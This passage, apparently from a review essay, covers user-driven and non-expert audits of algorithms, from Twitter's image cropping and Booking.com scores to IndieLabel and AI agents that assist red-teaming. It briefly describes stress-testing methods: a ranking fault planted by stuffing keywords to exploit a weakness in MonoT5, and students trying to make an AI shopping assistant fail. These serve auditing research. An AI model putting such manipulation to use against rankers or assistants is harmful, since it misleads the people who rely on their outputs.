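Prabhu and colleagues tested the kind of photograph that users had complained about, using 336 full-length pictures of women at red-carpet events in front of logo-covered backdrops. Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41%) to the body. Often the highest-scoring point was a logo or a fashion accessory, and the woman's body happened to be next to it. Google's software failed to show the whole face in only three of the pictures, and Apple's always focused on the face.

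This confirms part of the complaint. The software often cropped women to the body in a kind of photograph that people posted, even if it had not learned to look at women's bodies as such. The 41% figure does not apply to photographs in general, because the researchers chose pictures likely to cause the problem. They also included no men, so the test cannot show whether men fared better.

This cropping case gives more support than the other to the view that experts miss harms. Twitter's researchers knew about the complaint and tested for the fault, but few of the photographs they sampled produced it, although users had already posted pictures that did.

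### Yelp and Booking.com

By 2011, small business owners had begun to suspect Yelp of hiding their positive reviews. Many said the reviews disappeared behind its filter, which is meant to remove unreliable reviews, after they refused to buy advertising from the company's sales staff. Losing positive reviews could hurt their business. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an extra half-star made restaurants 30–49% more likely to fill their seats.

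The owners compared their experiences on Yelp's discussion forums. Other users suggested instead that the filter might be removing reviews from accounts that looked fake because they had no photograph, few friends or few previous reviews. Some owners studied which reviews the filter had removed, and some reviewers posted new ones to see whether they would appear.

Nobody proved that refusing to advertise on Yelp made a difference. Lawsuits against the company failed, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence. They count almost 700 lawsuits, but the title of a news article they cite refers to nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator.

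The owners' method could not have settled the question, because owners who refused to advertise had no reason to visit the forum unless they then lost a good review. A fair test would have compared a random sample of businesses that refused with a similar sample that paid, using reviews from before and after the sales call.

Booking.com asked guests to rate several aspects of their stay and calculated an overall score out of 10. Guests who gave the lowest rating for everything expected a score of 0 or 1, but the site gave the hotel 2.5. They tried other combinations and could not get a lower score. Because the site had no forum, they reported the problem in their written reviews, and some adjusted their ratings to bring the overall score closer to what they meant.

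A researcher who had come across the problem as a guest later carried out a formal audit that confirmed the users' finding. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves. Some users also suspected that the company inflated scores to make poor hotels look better. The minimum of 2.5 is consistent with that but does not prove it.

The publicity a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The Yelp case attracted far more publicity than the Booking.com case, although only the Booking.com users had proved their claim.

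### Who does the work

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied how users divide the work. They searched Twitter for discussion of four cases and used software to discard irrelevant results, which left 17,984 tweets. Two of the cases were Twitter's racial cropping and the credit limits on Apple's card. The other two were:

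- ImageNet Roulette, a 2019 art project that let people upload photographs and see the labels, often offensive, that a model trained on a well-known set of images gave them; and
- Portrait AI, an app that redrew users' photographs as European paintings and often made people of colour look white.

The researchers classified 1,800 tweets by hand, then trained software to classify the rest. They identified five roles that a tweet could play and gave each tweet at most one.

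| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: suggesting an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection: sharing a result or experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification: spreading news or inviting others | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation: relating the case to wider issues | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
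| Escalation: reacting, often emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Total tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |

The smaller percentages are rough, because the software misclassified about 12% of tweets when the researchers tested it. "Evidence" is also a loose category, because many people who posted their Portrait AI pictures were only sharing them for fun.

In the Twitter cropping case, 10,160 people took part, and 94% of them tweeted only once. The other 600 or so wrote about 16% of the tweets, so no small group produced most of the discussion. But relatively few people did any testing, since only about 1,100 tweets offered evidence and at most 11% of the participants could have written them. Most of the rest reacted to what others had found.

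Seven of the ten accounts that tweeted most about cropping belonged to people whose profiles showed a research or technical background. The accounts that got the most likes and retweets were mostly different ones, and they tended to have more followers.

Li and colleagues argue that brief reactions are useful because they attract journalists, companies and regulators. Their data is consistent with this argument but cannot prove it. Fewer than 90 tweets in the Apple Card discussion offered evidence, yet New York's financial regulator announced an investigation two days after the first complaint. Celebrities, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had joined the discussion. Portrait AI users posted about 1,000 pictures but attracted little press coverage. The developer apologized in the app's description and promised a fix, but had not delivered one when the researchers wrote their paper.

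The regulator found no unlawful discrimination by Apple Card, while an obvious fault in Portrait AI's pictures remained. Attention therefore mattered more than evidence in these two cases, which is a weakness of everyday auditing as a way of setting priorities.

### How the cases came to notice

Shen and colleagues started with well-known cases that at least one of them already knew, then searched news sites and social media for words such as "algorithm", "bias" and "harm". Li and colleagues deliberately chose highly visible cases. Both methods are likely to miss false alarms that users quickly dropped and real faults that nobody managed to publicise.

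The cases are therefore good evidence that users can find real faults, but not of how often users find them or how often users are wrong. Shen and colleagues present the cases as illustrations and acknowledge that the collection is not comprehensive.

Many of the people who started these audits were not laypeople either. Going by Shen and colleagues' descriptions, researchers started six of the 15, including the art project. A programmer, a computer engineer and a technology entrepreneur started three more, and groups of users started the remaining six.

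Shen and colleagues count the researchers as everyday users because most of them came across the fault during ordinary use of a product. Three of them, Latanya Sweeney, Safiya Noble and Joy Buolamwini, then investigated it with formal research methods. Their cases support the idea that personal experience helps people notice harm, but provide much less evidence about what someone without training can do after noticing it.

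It is also unclear in most of the cases whether anyone had tested for the fault before users found it, although Twitter described its earlier tests. This matters because an expert who never looked for a problem has not failed in the same way as one who looked and missed it.

### Why striking results can mislead

Even if every user reports honestly, a collection of posts can give a false impression. Suppose Twitter's software had been unbiased, and 1,000 users had each tested it on 10 different pairs of faces, each with one white and one Black face.

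Ten tests with two possible results can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways. In 45 of them the software selects the white face exactly eight times, in 10 it does so nine times, and in one it does so every time. The chance of eight or more is therefore 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%.

About 55 of the 1,000 users would get such a result and might well post it. If the other 945 said nothing, everyone else would see only 55 independent tests, all of which seemed to show racism.

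If the software selected the white face 54% of the time, as in Twitter's larger study, about 89 users would get eight or more white faces. Someone reading the posts would struggle to tell that number from the 55 expected from unbiased software, especially without knowing how many people had run a test.

Selective reporting can also hide bias. In Prabhu's 2020 test, Twitter's photo algorithm selected slightly more Black faces than white ones, and he then reconsidered plans for a larger study. According to VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, he feared that people would use the result to deny that the software was racist. His concern was understandable, but if researchers publish only the results that support a complaint, nobody can tell whether the complaint is correct.

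The same 1,000 users could have got a clear answer without any extra testing if they had recorded every result and pooled them. In 10,000 tests, an unbiased system would select the white face about 5,000 times, and 95% of the time the total would be between about 4,900 and 5,100. If the system selected the white face 54% of the time, the total would be about 5,400.

For this to work, the users would have to agree in advance which photographs to use, how many pairs to test and what would count as bias. Otherwise some might stop as soon as they got a striking result, or discard pairs that seemed unhelpful. They would also need many different photographs. Twitter's software always cropped a given picture the same way, so a thousand people posting the same picture of Obama and McConnell would provide no more evidence than one person posting it.

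Social media made this kind of coordination difficult. Li and colleagues found that the cropping discussion was spread over 883 conversations, and users often could not tell what others had already tried. Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants could take on the job of summarising the findings so far.

Pooling would not have corrected a poor choice of photographs. Twitter's researchers planned their test for crops of women's bodies and reported all the results, but largely missed the problem with logos. If they had sampled the kinds of pictures that users complained about, including red-carpet photographs, the same test could have measured how often the problem occurred.

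Chatbots are harder to test in this way because they may give different answers to the same question, and a screenshot records only one. To show that a chatbot treats two groups differently, users would have to ask each question many times and keep all the answers, including the unremarkable ones. All 15 of Shen and colleagues' cases date from 2021 or earlier and none involves a modern chatbot, so they cannot show whether users find failures in such systems that experts have missed.

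## What non-experts find when they are asked to audit

Organised studies give a fuller picture of how often users are right than well-known cases do, because researchers recruit the participants, set them a task and keep all the answers, including the dull ones.

A non-expert auditor may find what an expert would have found, find a new kind of harm that experts had overlooked, or raise a false alarm. The case for non-expert auditors depends mostly on the new harms. But several studies measure success by agreement with experts, which doesn't distinguish new harms from false alarms. If a group of users reports ten faults and six are on the experts' own list, the users score 60% whether the other four are false alarms or harms the experts missed.

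### How experience guides the search

An early study, *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022), looked at how people search for harmful behaviour. The 23 participants were aged 20 to 64. The researchers prioritised people from marginalised groups, and nobody who applied described themselves as very conservative.

Each participant first spent about an hour on a video call, using Google Images and thinking aloud. The researchers set five tasks they expected to produce biased results, such as finding a picture of a librarian, a thug or a wedding. Participants usually noticed the bias the researchers had in mind, and sometimes noticed others. The researchers had chosen weddings because the results left out non-Western ceremonies and same-sex couples. Many participants pointed out that the results also left out disabled people.

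Participants then made up their own searches, drawing largely on their lives, people close to them and the media. One searched for "maid" after thinking of the film *The Help*. Another tried "gamer" because of conversations with a partner who played video games. A self-described plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" included few larger bodies. Seventeen of the 23 participants drew on such experience at some point.

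Experience could also mislead participants. Some searched for a term because they expected bias, then concluded, on little or no evidence, that they had found it. Others were more careful. One expected pictures of "cooking" to show women at home, and accepted that they did not. Participants also disagreed about what they saw. In the results for "beautiful woman", one found every race represented and another saw no variety in skin tone. Participants sometimes judged results fair because they included a single picture of someone from a minority, and sometimes judged them unfair for the same reason.

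For the next two weeks, 22 of the participants kept a diary of possible harms. They submitted 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use of websites and apps and 86 from deliberate searching. In 77 of the reports, the participant described behaviour that was both algorithmic and harmful. The researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about. They sorted the reports by what participants had written, without testing the systems again, so some of the 77 may be mistaken and some of the other 83 may involve real algorithmic harms.

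Small groups later discussed some of the reports in workshops, but often lacked the information to judge them. According to one report, a search for "pretty ear piercings" had returned only white women, but a group member thought the pictures might have come from a jeweller's advertisement. Another group, discussing YouTube's recommendations, wanted to know the user's search history and whether personalised advertising was switched on, which an expert would also have needed to know.

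### How 14 teenagers audited a TikTok tool

Most of the diary reports described a single observation, not a full audit. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teenagers built small machine-learning applications and audited one another's. *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial system.

The 14 participants were 14 or 15 years old and belonged to an after-school science programme in the north-eastern United States. All but one identified as African American, Asian American or multiracial. They audited the image generator in Effect House, software for designing TikTok filters. The generator takes a photograph of a person and a written prompt, and returns an altered picture.

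The teenagers had already spent a week designing filters and auditing each other's. Each group had run about 30 tests on average, too few to support firm conclusions. In the second week, the researchers had everyone work on one large audit, which took four days.

The teenagers began forming a hypothesis by trying whatever they liked. One found that the software turned a dog into a cat, and another that it did not work on upside-down faces. A boy called Kayden in the study entered two prompts with the same photograph of a Black woman. The software produced a white woman for "tennis player" and a Black man for "basketball player". The lead facilitator then combined several of the group's ideas into the hypothesis that the software reinforces gender and race stereotypes about occupations.

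The teenagers chose which occupations to test, drawing on people they knew and stereotypes they had encountered, whereas researchers who audit image generators often start from the US government's list of occupations. One boy suggested nurses because his mother and her friends, all Black women, were nurses. He also suggested chefs, saying people picture them as white, and another boy objected that this was "just racism". The first boy replied that he thought they were supposed to look for stereotypes. The final 25 occupations included rapper and nail technician, which the researchers had not seen in any expert-led study.

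The group put each of 25 occupations into four phrases, such as "a tired judge" and "a judge with friends". They applied every phrase to 12 photographs, mostly of celebrities, which the researchers had selected for variety in race and gender. That made 1,200 tests, or 48 for each occupation.

Running the tests took two and a half hours. Everyone used the same settings and pasted the results into a shared table the researchers had built. The work was repetitive, and some participants strayed from it to try their own experiments. Kayden, for example, typed in his own name as a prompt.

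The teenagers analysed the results in small teams, using different methods. Some judged by eye whether the person looked older or more feminine than in the original photograph. One girl described the changes in words until a facilitator suggested counting them, and then scored each picture for masculinity and femininity. Another team decided that "older" was too subjective and counted wrinkles and grey hair instead. One boy, on his own initiative, raised the prompt strength from 0.5 to 1.0, repeated some tests and saw changes of gender that had not appeared at the lower setting.

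Most teams reported their findings in TikTok videos, and one made slides. They discussed who needed to know: the software's developers, the people who design filters with it, and other teenagers who might wonder why a filter had changed their face.

The teenagers chose the occupations, decided what to measure and drew the conclusions, so they had far more control than crowdworkers usually get. The researchers still worded the hypothesis, chose the photographs and organised the testing.

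### Two counts of the same images

Three researchers then classified the 1,200 images themselves to check the teenagers' conclusions. The table shows the findings that are easiest to compare.

| Finding | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Rappers with facial hair | 95% | 100% |
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
| Fast-food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
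| Nail technicians who looked feminine | 87% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

Some of the gaps are trivial. For carpenters, the two sides disagreed about only one picture if both counted all 48. The researchers counted stubble as facial hair, which may explain the difference for rappers.

For nail technicians, the teenager and the researchers measured different things. The teenager asked whether the person looked more feminine than in the original photograph, while the researchers asked whether the person looked feminine at all. A man whose features the software had softened slightly would count under the teenager's measure but not under the researchers'.

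The gap for priests is harder to dismiss because it is about eight of the 48 pictures. The pair who counted the priests used only the categories male and female, while the researchers also allowed "ambiguous", so doubtful cases may explain the gap. But the same pair recorded every judge as female. The researchers also found that judges looked feminine more often than masculine, though judges were not among their four most feminine occupations, the lowest of which was 75% feminine.

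Morales-Navarro and colleagues conclude that the figures differed slightly and the conclusions were similar. That is fair for the direction of the bias, which the teenagers got right in each of these cases, but they considerably overstated its size for priests and judges.

The teams' choice of occupations could also have exaggerated the overall pattern. They analysed only 13 of the 25, and members of one team said they had picked those where the pictures changed most. Choosing the sample in advance would have avoided this.

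Expert opinion can be an unreliable standard for judging other people's audits. One boy reported that the software had darkened the skin in every picture of a rapper. The researchers tried to record changes in skin tone too, but agreed with one another only about half the time. They had the same trouble deciding whether a person looked more masculine or more feminine. They dropped the skin-tone measure and instead recorded whether the person seemed to belong to a different racial group, which happened in 60% of the rapper pictures and 13% of all pictures. This neither confirms nor refutes the boy's claim, because skin can darken without a person appearing to change race.

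The study's best evidence that non-experts can widen an audit is that they noticed changes in age. The hypothesis mentioned only gender and race, but five of the six teams reported changes in age. When the researchers added age to their own analysis, it showed the largest effect of the three. Wrinkles or grey hair appeared or disappeared in 47% of the pictures, and the software added wrinkles in 40%. The researchers knew of no other audit of bias in images that had examined age.

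The 40% figure probably overstates how often the software made people look old. The researchers counted smile lines as wrinkles, and a quarter of the prompts asked for someone happy. Nobody tested a prompt without an occupation, so some of the ageing may come from the filter. Neither problem explains the differences between occupations, because every occupation was tested with the same phrases and photographs. Signs of age changed in 83% of the pictures of priests and presidents, well above the average.

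A more basic limit of the comparison is that the researchers analysed pictures the teenagers had already produced, and had read the teenagers' reports first. The agreement between the researchers and the teenagers shows that the teenagers could interpret the results competently, but not that 12 photographs, each used once with each prompt, made a good test. It also does not show what the researchers would have found if they had started from scratch.

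### What a short lesson changes

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, gave teenagers more freedom over what to test, but much less time. The 17 participants were aged 13 to 17, and most were girls with some experience of computing. In a two-hour session, they tried to "break" an image generator, Google Images and Google's search suggestions. Breaking a system meant getting it to produce something they considered wrong or harmful, or disagreed with.

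Hobbies helped some non-experts spot errors. A girl who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated garment were not real stitches, and one who knew about sharks noticed that a generated image showed the wrong species. Others tried slang they expected the software not to recognize, such as "brain rot". A computer scientist might well have missed these errors, though most would do little harm.

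After this first round, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on bias, with examples involving race and gender, then ran a shorter second round. The share of prompts about identity rose from 11.4% to 48.4%. Factual checks fell from 16.7% to 4.7%, and prompts about controversial topics halved. The teenagers then used a prototype tool that showed two prompts' results side by side. The tool's introduction compared pairs such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow", and every report the teenagers wrote with it was about identity.

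Solyst and colleagues see the shift as a sign that the teenagers had begun to think about AI's social effects as well as its technical failings. They also warn that this kind of support could narrow what young people look for. No group did a second round without the lesson, so some participants may have run out of other ideas. Still, the change was so large, and matched the examples so closely, that the lesson very probably caused much of it. Training that helps people find familiar problems may therefore make them less likely to discover new kinds of harm.

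The researchers counted few false alarms. They agreed that harm was present in 19 of the 20 reports written with the tool and found the reasoning convincing in 18. They also agreed with all 32 entries from the earlier rounds in which a teenager claimed to have broken a system.

With only 20 reports, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The researchers had just taught the teenagers what to count as harmful bias, and they read each teenager's explanation before judging the report. They checked only the problems that the teenagers reported, so to learn what the teenagers missed, someone would have to examine the outputs they accepted as harmless.

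### Judging a system from its description

Members of the public cannot type prompts into the software that a city uses to allocate housing. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people to judge 13 systems of this kind from written descriptions, with each person assessing up to three. The systems included programs for detecting immigration fraud, distributing vaccines and monitoring students' progress.

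The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They first watched a three-minute video about bias in AI and had to pass a short quiz on it. They also saw a worked example by a fictional social worker who was concerned about access to housing and jobs.

For each system, the researchers had listed the groups they expected it to harm, and participants chose from a menu of groups. Most participants (81.5%) picked at least one expected group, and on average they picked 51.6% of the expected groups. They usually recognised risks connected with race or national origin, but often overlooked those connected with gender, age or being a parent.

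These scores are a weak test of judgement, since anyone who ticked every box would have scored 100% on both. False alarms therefore matter as much as matches, but the study can identify them only by comparing participants' choices with the researchers' own list. Participants sometimes chose sexual orientation, marital status or military service, which the researchers had not listed for any system. Jackson and colleagues call these choices "false positives", but allow that they may reflect a broader social awareness. A program that allocates housing, for example, could plausibly disadvantage unmarried couples. Without a working system to test, nobody can say whether the participants were wrong or the researchers' list was too short.

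The risk ratings raise the same difficulty. The researchers scored each system's potential for harm from 1 to 5, and participants rated how risky a mistake would be on a similar scale. Participants' ratings rose by 0.14 for each extra point in the researchers' score, a difference of little more than half a point between the mildest and the most serious systems.

The researchers and participants disagreed most about software that evaluates teaching materials. The researchers gave it a 1, the lowest score of all. Participants gave it 4.00 on average, higher than their average for the housing allocation program, which the researchers had scored as a 5. Participants may have misjudged the stakes, or they may have pictured software marking down books about minorities, which the researchers had not considered.

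Gender, age and membership of a minority did not reliably predict how risky people thought a system was. This need not contradict DeVos and colleagues' finding that personal experience guides the search for harm, because their participants were deciding what to look for, which leaves more room for experience than rating risk on a five-point scale does. The 2026 study is better evidence about planning an audit than about carrying one out. It suggests that lay people can help to list who might be at risk, but that a few of them working alone will leave gaps.

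### A planted fault

Arguments about whose judgement should count matter less if the researchers know the right answer in advance. To make sure they did, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, built a search engine for a copy of English-language Wikipedia and tampered with it. They held three workshops in Glasgow with 21 people in total, many of them students.

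Participants first searched for "famous doctor" using a program that matches keywords, and the results were poor. They then repeated the search with MonoT5, a neural network that reorders results by meaning, and got mostly biographies of doctors. On a standard measure of relevance that runs from 0 to 1, the researchers scored the keyword program at 0.09 and MonoT5 at 1.

The participants agreed that MonoT5's results were relevant, but noticed that most of the doctors were dead, male and European. A relevance score does not measure this harm, but an expert-led audit could, and researchers have measured gender and race in search results for years. The facilitators had also just shown the group a search for "chemist" with a similar lack of variety.

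In discussion, participants also named wider dangers, including political polarisation and the concentration of power in a few companies. Rezk and colleagues sorted these concerns into four categories, ranging from misplaced trust to effects on society. The concerns could help an auditor decide what to investigate, but participants were talking about search engines in general, and nobody tested whether the one in the study had any of these effects.

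For the planted fault, which came last, the researchers took a biography that normally ranked 17th in a search for "Tylenol", the painkiller, and added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. The change exploited a known weakness in MonoT5 and lifted the page into the top five. Although the screen showed only five results and the participants knew they were auditing the system, they accepted the ranking at first. They questioned the page only after the facilitators had urged them several times to look more closely.

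The researchers think that MonoT5's earlier success had made people trust it. That is plausible, but participants did the tasks in the same order in every workshop, so they may also have been tired after two hours of work. The workshops show that non-experts can overlook a plainly visible fault, but no experts attempted the task, so it is unclear whether trained auditors would have done better.

### A head-to-head test

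None of these studies had experts and non-experts audit the same system separately. In the TikTok study, the two groups drew their conclusions from the same set of tests. The search workshops used a system with a known fault but included no experts. A direct comparison would need both groups to run their own tests on a system with a known fault.

Researchers could recruit teams of trained auditors and teams of non-experts, including people the system is likely to affect. Every team would have the same size, access and number of hours. The instructions should contain no examples of bias, because a few examples strongly influenced the teenagers in the study by Solyst and colleagues. Some expert teams could also have an adviser from an affected group, to test whether advice is enough.

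The researchers should use a working system that they control, so that they can plant faults in it and measure how many each team misses. The teams should also report any other harm they find, because the planted faults include only problems that the researchers were able to imagine. A chatbot would be a good choice, since millions of people use chatbots and none of these studies tested one.

To score the reports blind, someone outside the project would first rewrite them all in a standard form, so that vocabulary did not reveal who had written them, and rerun the tests to see whether the reported behaviour recurred. A panel of experts and affected people would then decide whether the behaviour was harmful, without knowing which team had reported it. The panel should publish its disagreements, because a split between the experts and the affected people may point to a harm that experts tend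 to dismiss.

Suppose the experts submit 20 reports and the panel confirms 18, while the non-experts submit 40 and the panel confirms 24. Suppose also that ten of the non-experts' confirmed harms appear in no expert's report. A single score for agreement would hide both these ten extra harms and the non-experts' 16 false alarms, compared with the experts' two. Whether the extra harms justify checking the false alarms depends on how serious the harms are and how much time and money each check takes.

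The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing studies. If half of the non-expert teams and 70% of the expert teams found a given fault, researchers would need about 93 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several faults would reduce the number of teams needed, but not proportionally, because a team that misses one fault may be more likely to miss the next.

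Equal time may also be unfair to users. Their main advantage could be the months they spend with a product before they notice that something is wrong, and a two-hour session removes that advantage. Researchers could run the test twice, once as a short session and once over several weeks of ordinary use, with both groups keeping a diary.

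## Software and AI agents that help non-experts audit

The teenagers who audited TikTok's image generator did a lot of repetitive testing, which few people would do without researchers to organise it. Developers have therefore tried to automate parts of an audit, such as choosing the tests, judging the outputs or writing the report. This reduces the time and skill users need, but it also gives the software's designers some influence over what the audit finds.

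### Predicting a user's opinion from 20 ratings

To check whether a toxicity classifier, software that scores how offensive comments are, treats their community fairly, someone could rate thousands of comments and compare their ratings with the software's scores. At ten seconds each, 5,000 comments would take about 14 hours. IndieLabel, the tool that Lam, Gordon and colleagues presented in *End-User Audits* (2022), reduces this to about 20 ratings, which would take a little over three minutes at that pace.

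The researchers tried it on Perspective API, a Google classifier. Publishers such as The New York Times have used the classifier to send comments to a moderator or reject them automatically. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the steps of an audit:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the borderline.
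2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a model that predicts how the user would rate the other comments.
3. The user picks a topic from a menu or defines one by listing words. A bar chart then shows where Perspective API agrees or disagrees with the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user reads some of the comments, selects those that reveal a problem and adds notes for a report to the developer.

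An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The prediction relies on collaborative filtering, a technique that many websites use to recommend films or products. Perspective API's training data includes ratings from many people. IndieLabel needs each person's ratings separately, not just the average for each comment, so it can give more weight to people who rate as the user does.

In this simplified example of the arithmetic, ratings run from 1 (not at all toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), and the auditor has rated comments A to D but not E.

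| | A | B | C | D | E | Average difference from auditor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | ? | – | – |
| Rater 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the average difference, so the rater most like the auditor counts most. The predicted rating for E is (2 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 3.5, which is 2. A plain average of the three ratings is about 2.7. If the classifier's score for E were equivalent to a 4, the software would show a gap of two points, suggesting that the classifier was too strict for this auditor.

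### What 17 auditors found

Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Earlier research had found that the API gave higher scores to text that mentioned race or gender identity, or that used phrases associated with African American English. The 17 participants reported the same kinds of problems as experts had.

They also raised problems that had received little attention. In two examples from Lam and colleagues, the classifier was too lenient on veiled hatred that perpetuates stigma and too strict on slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. Some participants thought it flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as sexual assault.

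This is some of the best evidence that software can help non-experts add to what experts know. But the comparison was with past audits, not with experts using the same tool.

The participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a comment used it as an insult, while others thought the word should not appear in their community at all. IndieLabel treats each user's opinion as the standard, so two users could submit opposite reports about the same comments and both be right by that standard, and the developer would still have to choose between the reports.

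### How prediction errors can create a false pattern

If the auditor in the example would have rated comment E as a 4, as the classifier did, then the predicted rating of 2 wrongly indicates that the auditor and the classifier disagree.

One such error does little harm, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction are more dangerous. An auditor might judge ordinary insults much as raters 1 and 2 do, but take a stricter view of comments about immigrants. If none of the first 20 comments mentioned immigrants, the software could not detect the difference. Suppose its predictions were two points too low for 40 out of 100 comments on the subject. The chart would make it look as if the classifier had judged those 40 comments too harshly. With 1,000 comments, it would show about 400, and the equally false result would look more convincing.

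Prediction errors can also hide a real fault. An auditor whose community has reclaimed a slur may be matched with raters who share their opinion of other insults but consider the slur toxic. The predictions would then agree with the classifier, so the chart would show no problem. This is most likely when few of the original raters belonged to the auditor's community, so the tool may work least well for some of the people it is meant to help.

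Reading the comments protects against false disagreements, because the auditor can see whether a comment really is toxic, but it does not reveal real disagreements that the software failed to show. A better check, which would take about five minutes, would be to rate a random sample of 30 comments on the chosen topic by hand. If the auditor disagreed with the classifier on 40% of all comments on that topic, the sample would usually contain between 7 and 17 disagreements. If they hardly ever disagreed, it would contain very few.

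The method also requires a suitable set of comments and ratings, which a company may not release. Outsiders can host an audit without the company's cooperation, but only once they have this data. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which collects reports of flaws in AI systems, helped to release a public version of IndieLabel. Lam, Pan and colleagues write in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that its users can send reports to the alliance's database. Google has since announced the end of Perspective API (*Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Anyone auditing a replacement this way would need to adapt IndieLabel and find individual ratings to use with it.

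### Invented people for testing advertisements

IndieLabel saves auditors the work of rating outputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to save them the work of creating fake users in *Why am I seeing this*, because this work normally makes a sock-puppet audit too difficult for a layperson.

Their tool starts from a user's suspicion, such as "I see this jewellery advert because I am a woman". A language model generates a fictional person with a weekly schedule and browsing history, then produces several versions that differ mainly in the characteristic the user wants to test. The tool loads each version's data into a browser and collects the advertisements that appear. The language model then estimates which group each advertisement is aimed at, for example by age or income, so the user can compare the results.

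The software identified advertisements with about 97% accuracy in a test on 205 websites. Fifteen people then used it to investigate their own suspicions. Chen and colleagues report that the participants confirmed their suspicions and found clear links between the invented people's characteristics and the advertisements.

Confirming suspicions is a weak test of a tool, because one that confirmed false suspicions would look just as successful. The experts who reviewed the invented people found them mostly credible but noticed some stereotyping, which could affect the results. If the model gives a poor person a browsing history full of discount shops, discount advertisements may result from that history and show nothing about how websites treat poor people who browse differently. The same model decides whom each advertisement is aimed at, and may apply the same stereotypes there. Researchers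 could check for this by including characteristics known to have no effect on the advertisements.

### Learning from other users

WeAudit, which Wesley Hanwen Deng and colleagues built for testing image generators, relies more on people. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) describe it as two connected loops, Investigate and Deliberate, which together cover exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying.

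A user tries prompts, checks the images carefully for anything harmful and reports any problem. The user then discusses it with others, who may have noticed something else or doubt that the problem is real. Either response can lead the user to run more tests. The user can consult worked examples and see what other people have tried, but has no AI assistant. Users who tested Twitter's image cropping had no such overview of other people's attempts.

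In a field study lasting several weeks, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Professionals who develop or evaluate AI systems thought the reports gave them enough to act on, and were interested in using such reports in their regular testing.

These results are encouraging, though the summary comes from a team that includes four of WeAudit's creators. The field study also tested the system as a whole, so it cannot show how much the discussion contributed. If a confident person speaks first in a discussion, the others may follow, and ten people who agree may provide little more evidence than one. Asking users to record their own judgement before they see anyone else's would preserve their independence.

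### AI agents at each step of an audit

Park and colleagues kept WeAudit's two loops but gave auditors AI agents to help with several steps. They called the approach Human-Agent Audit Collaboration and tested it on an AI shopping assistant they built for the study.

Before each attempt to make the assistant fail, one agent suggests messages to send. The auditor can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and then reads the assistant's reply without help. A second agent, the Detector, then points out possible failures and rates their severity. A third drafts a report for the auditor to correct and submit. A fourth groups the finished reports for the company's staff, who decide which findings matter.

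The researchers settled on this division of work over four months, in 15 meetings with three professionals who had audited AI systems in online retail. They wanted AI to help with ideas and paperwork while people kept control of the judgements.

The 71 auditors were students on one university course. They studied subjects ranging from business and public policy to computer science, and most had never tried red-teaming. After a demonstration, each spent 12 minutes auditing with the agents and 12 minutes without. About half started with the agents, so practice should not have favoured either condition overall.

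| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts by all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different approaches tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of product tested per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure covered per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

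The average success rate more than tripled with the agents, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 71 auditors, 30 did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success in either condition.

The agents helped individual students try more approaches and products, but the increase in types of failure was too small to rule out chance. As a group, the students had covered every approach and every type of failure without the agents. The software therefore spread existing ideas among more people without adding new categories. That could be useful to a community group with three testers, but would matter little to a company with 71.

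Some students found the suggestions helpful when they did not know where to start. Others felt the suggestions limited their thinking, and six described writing later messages in the same style or sticking to the same ideas. An agent can therefore broaden what one person tries while making different people's audits more alike. The short lesson on bias that Solyst and colleagues gave teenagers seems to have had a similar narrowing effect.

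### When people accept an agent's judgement

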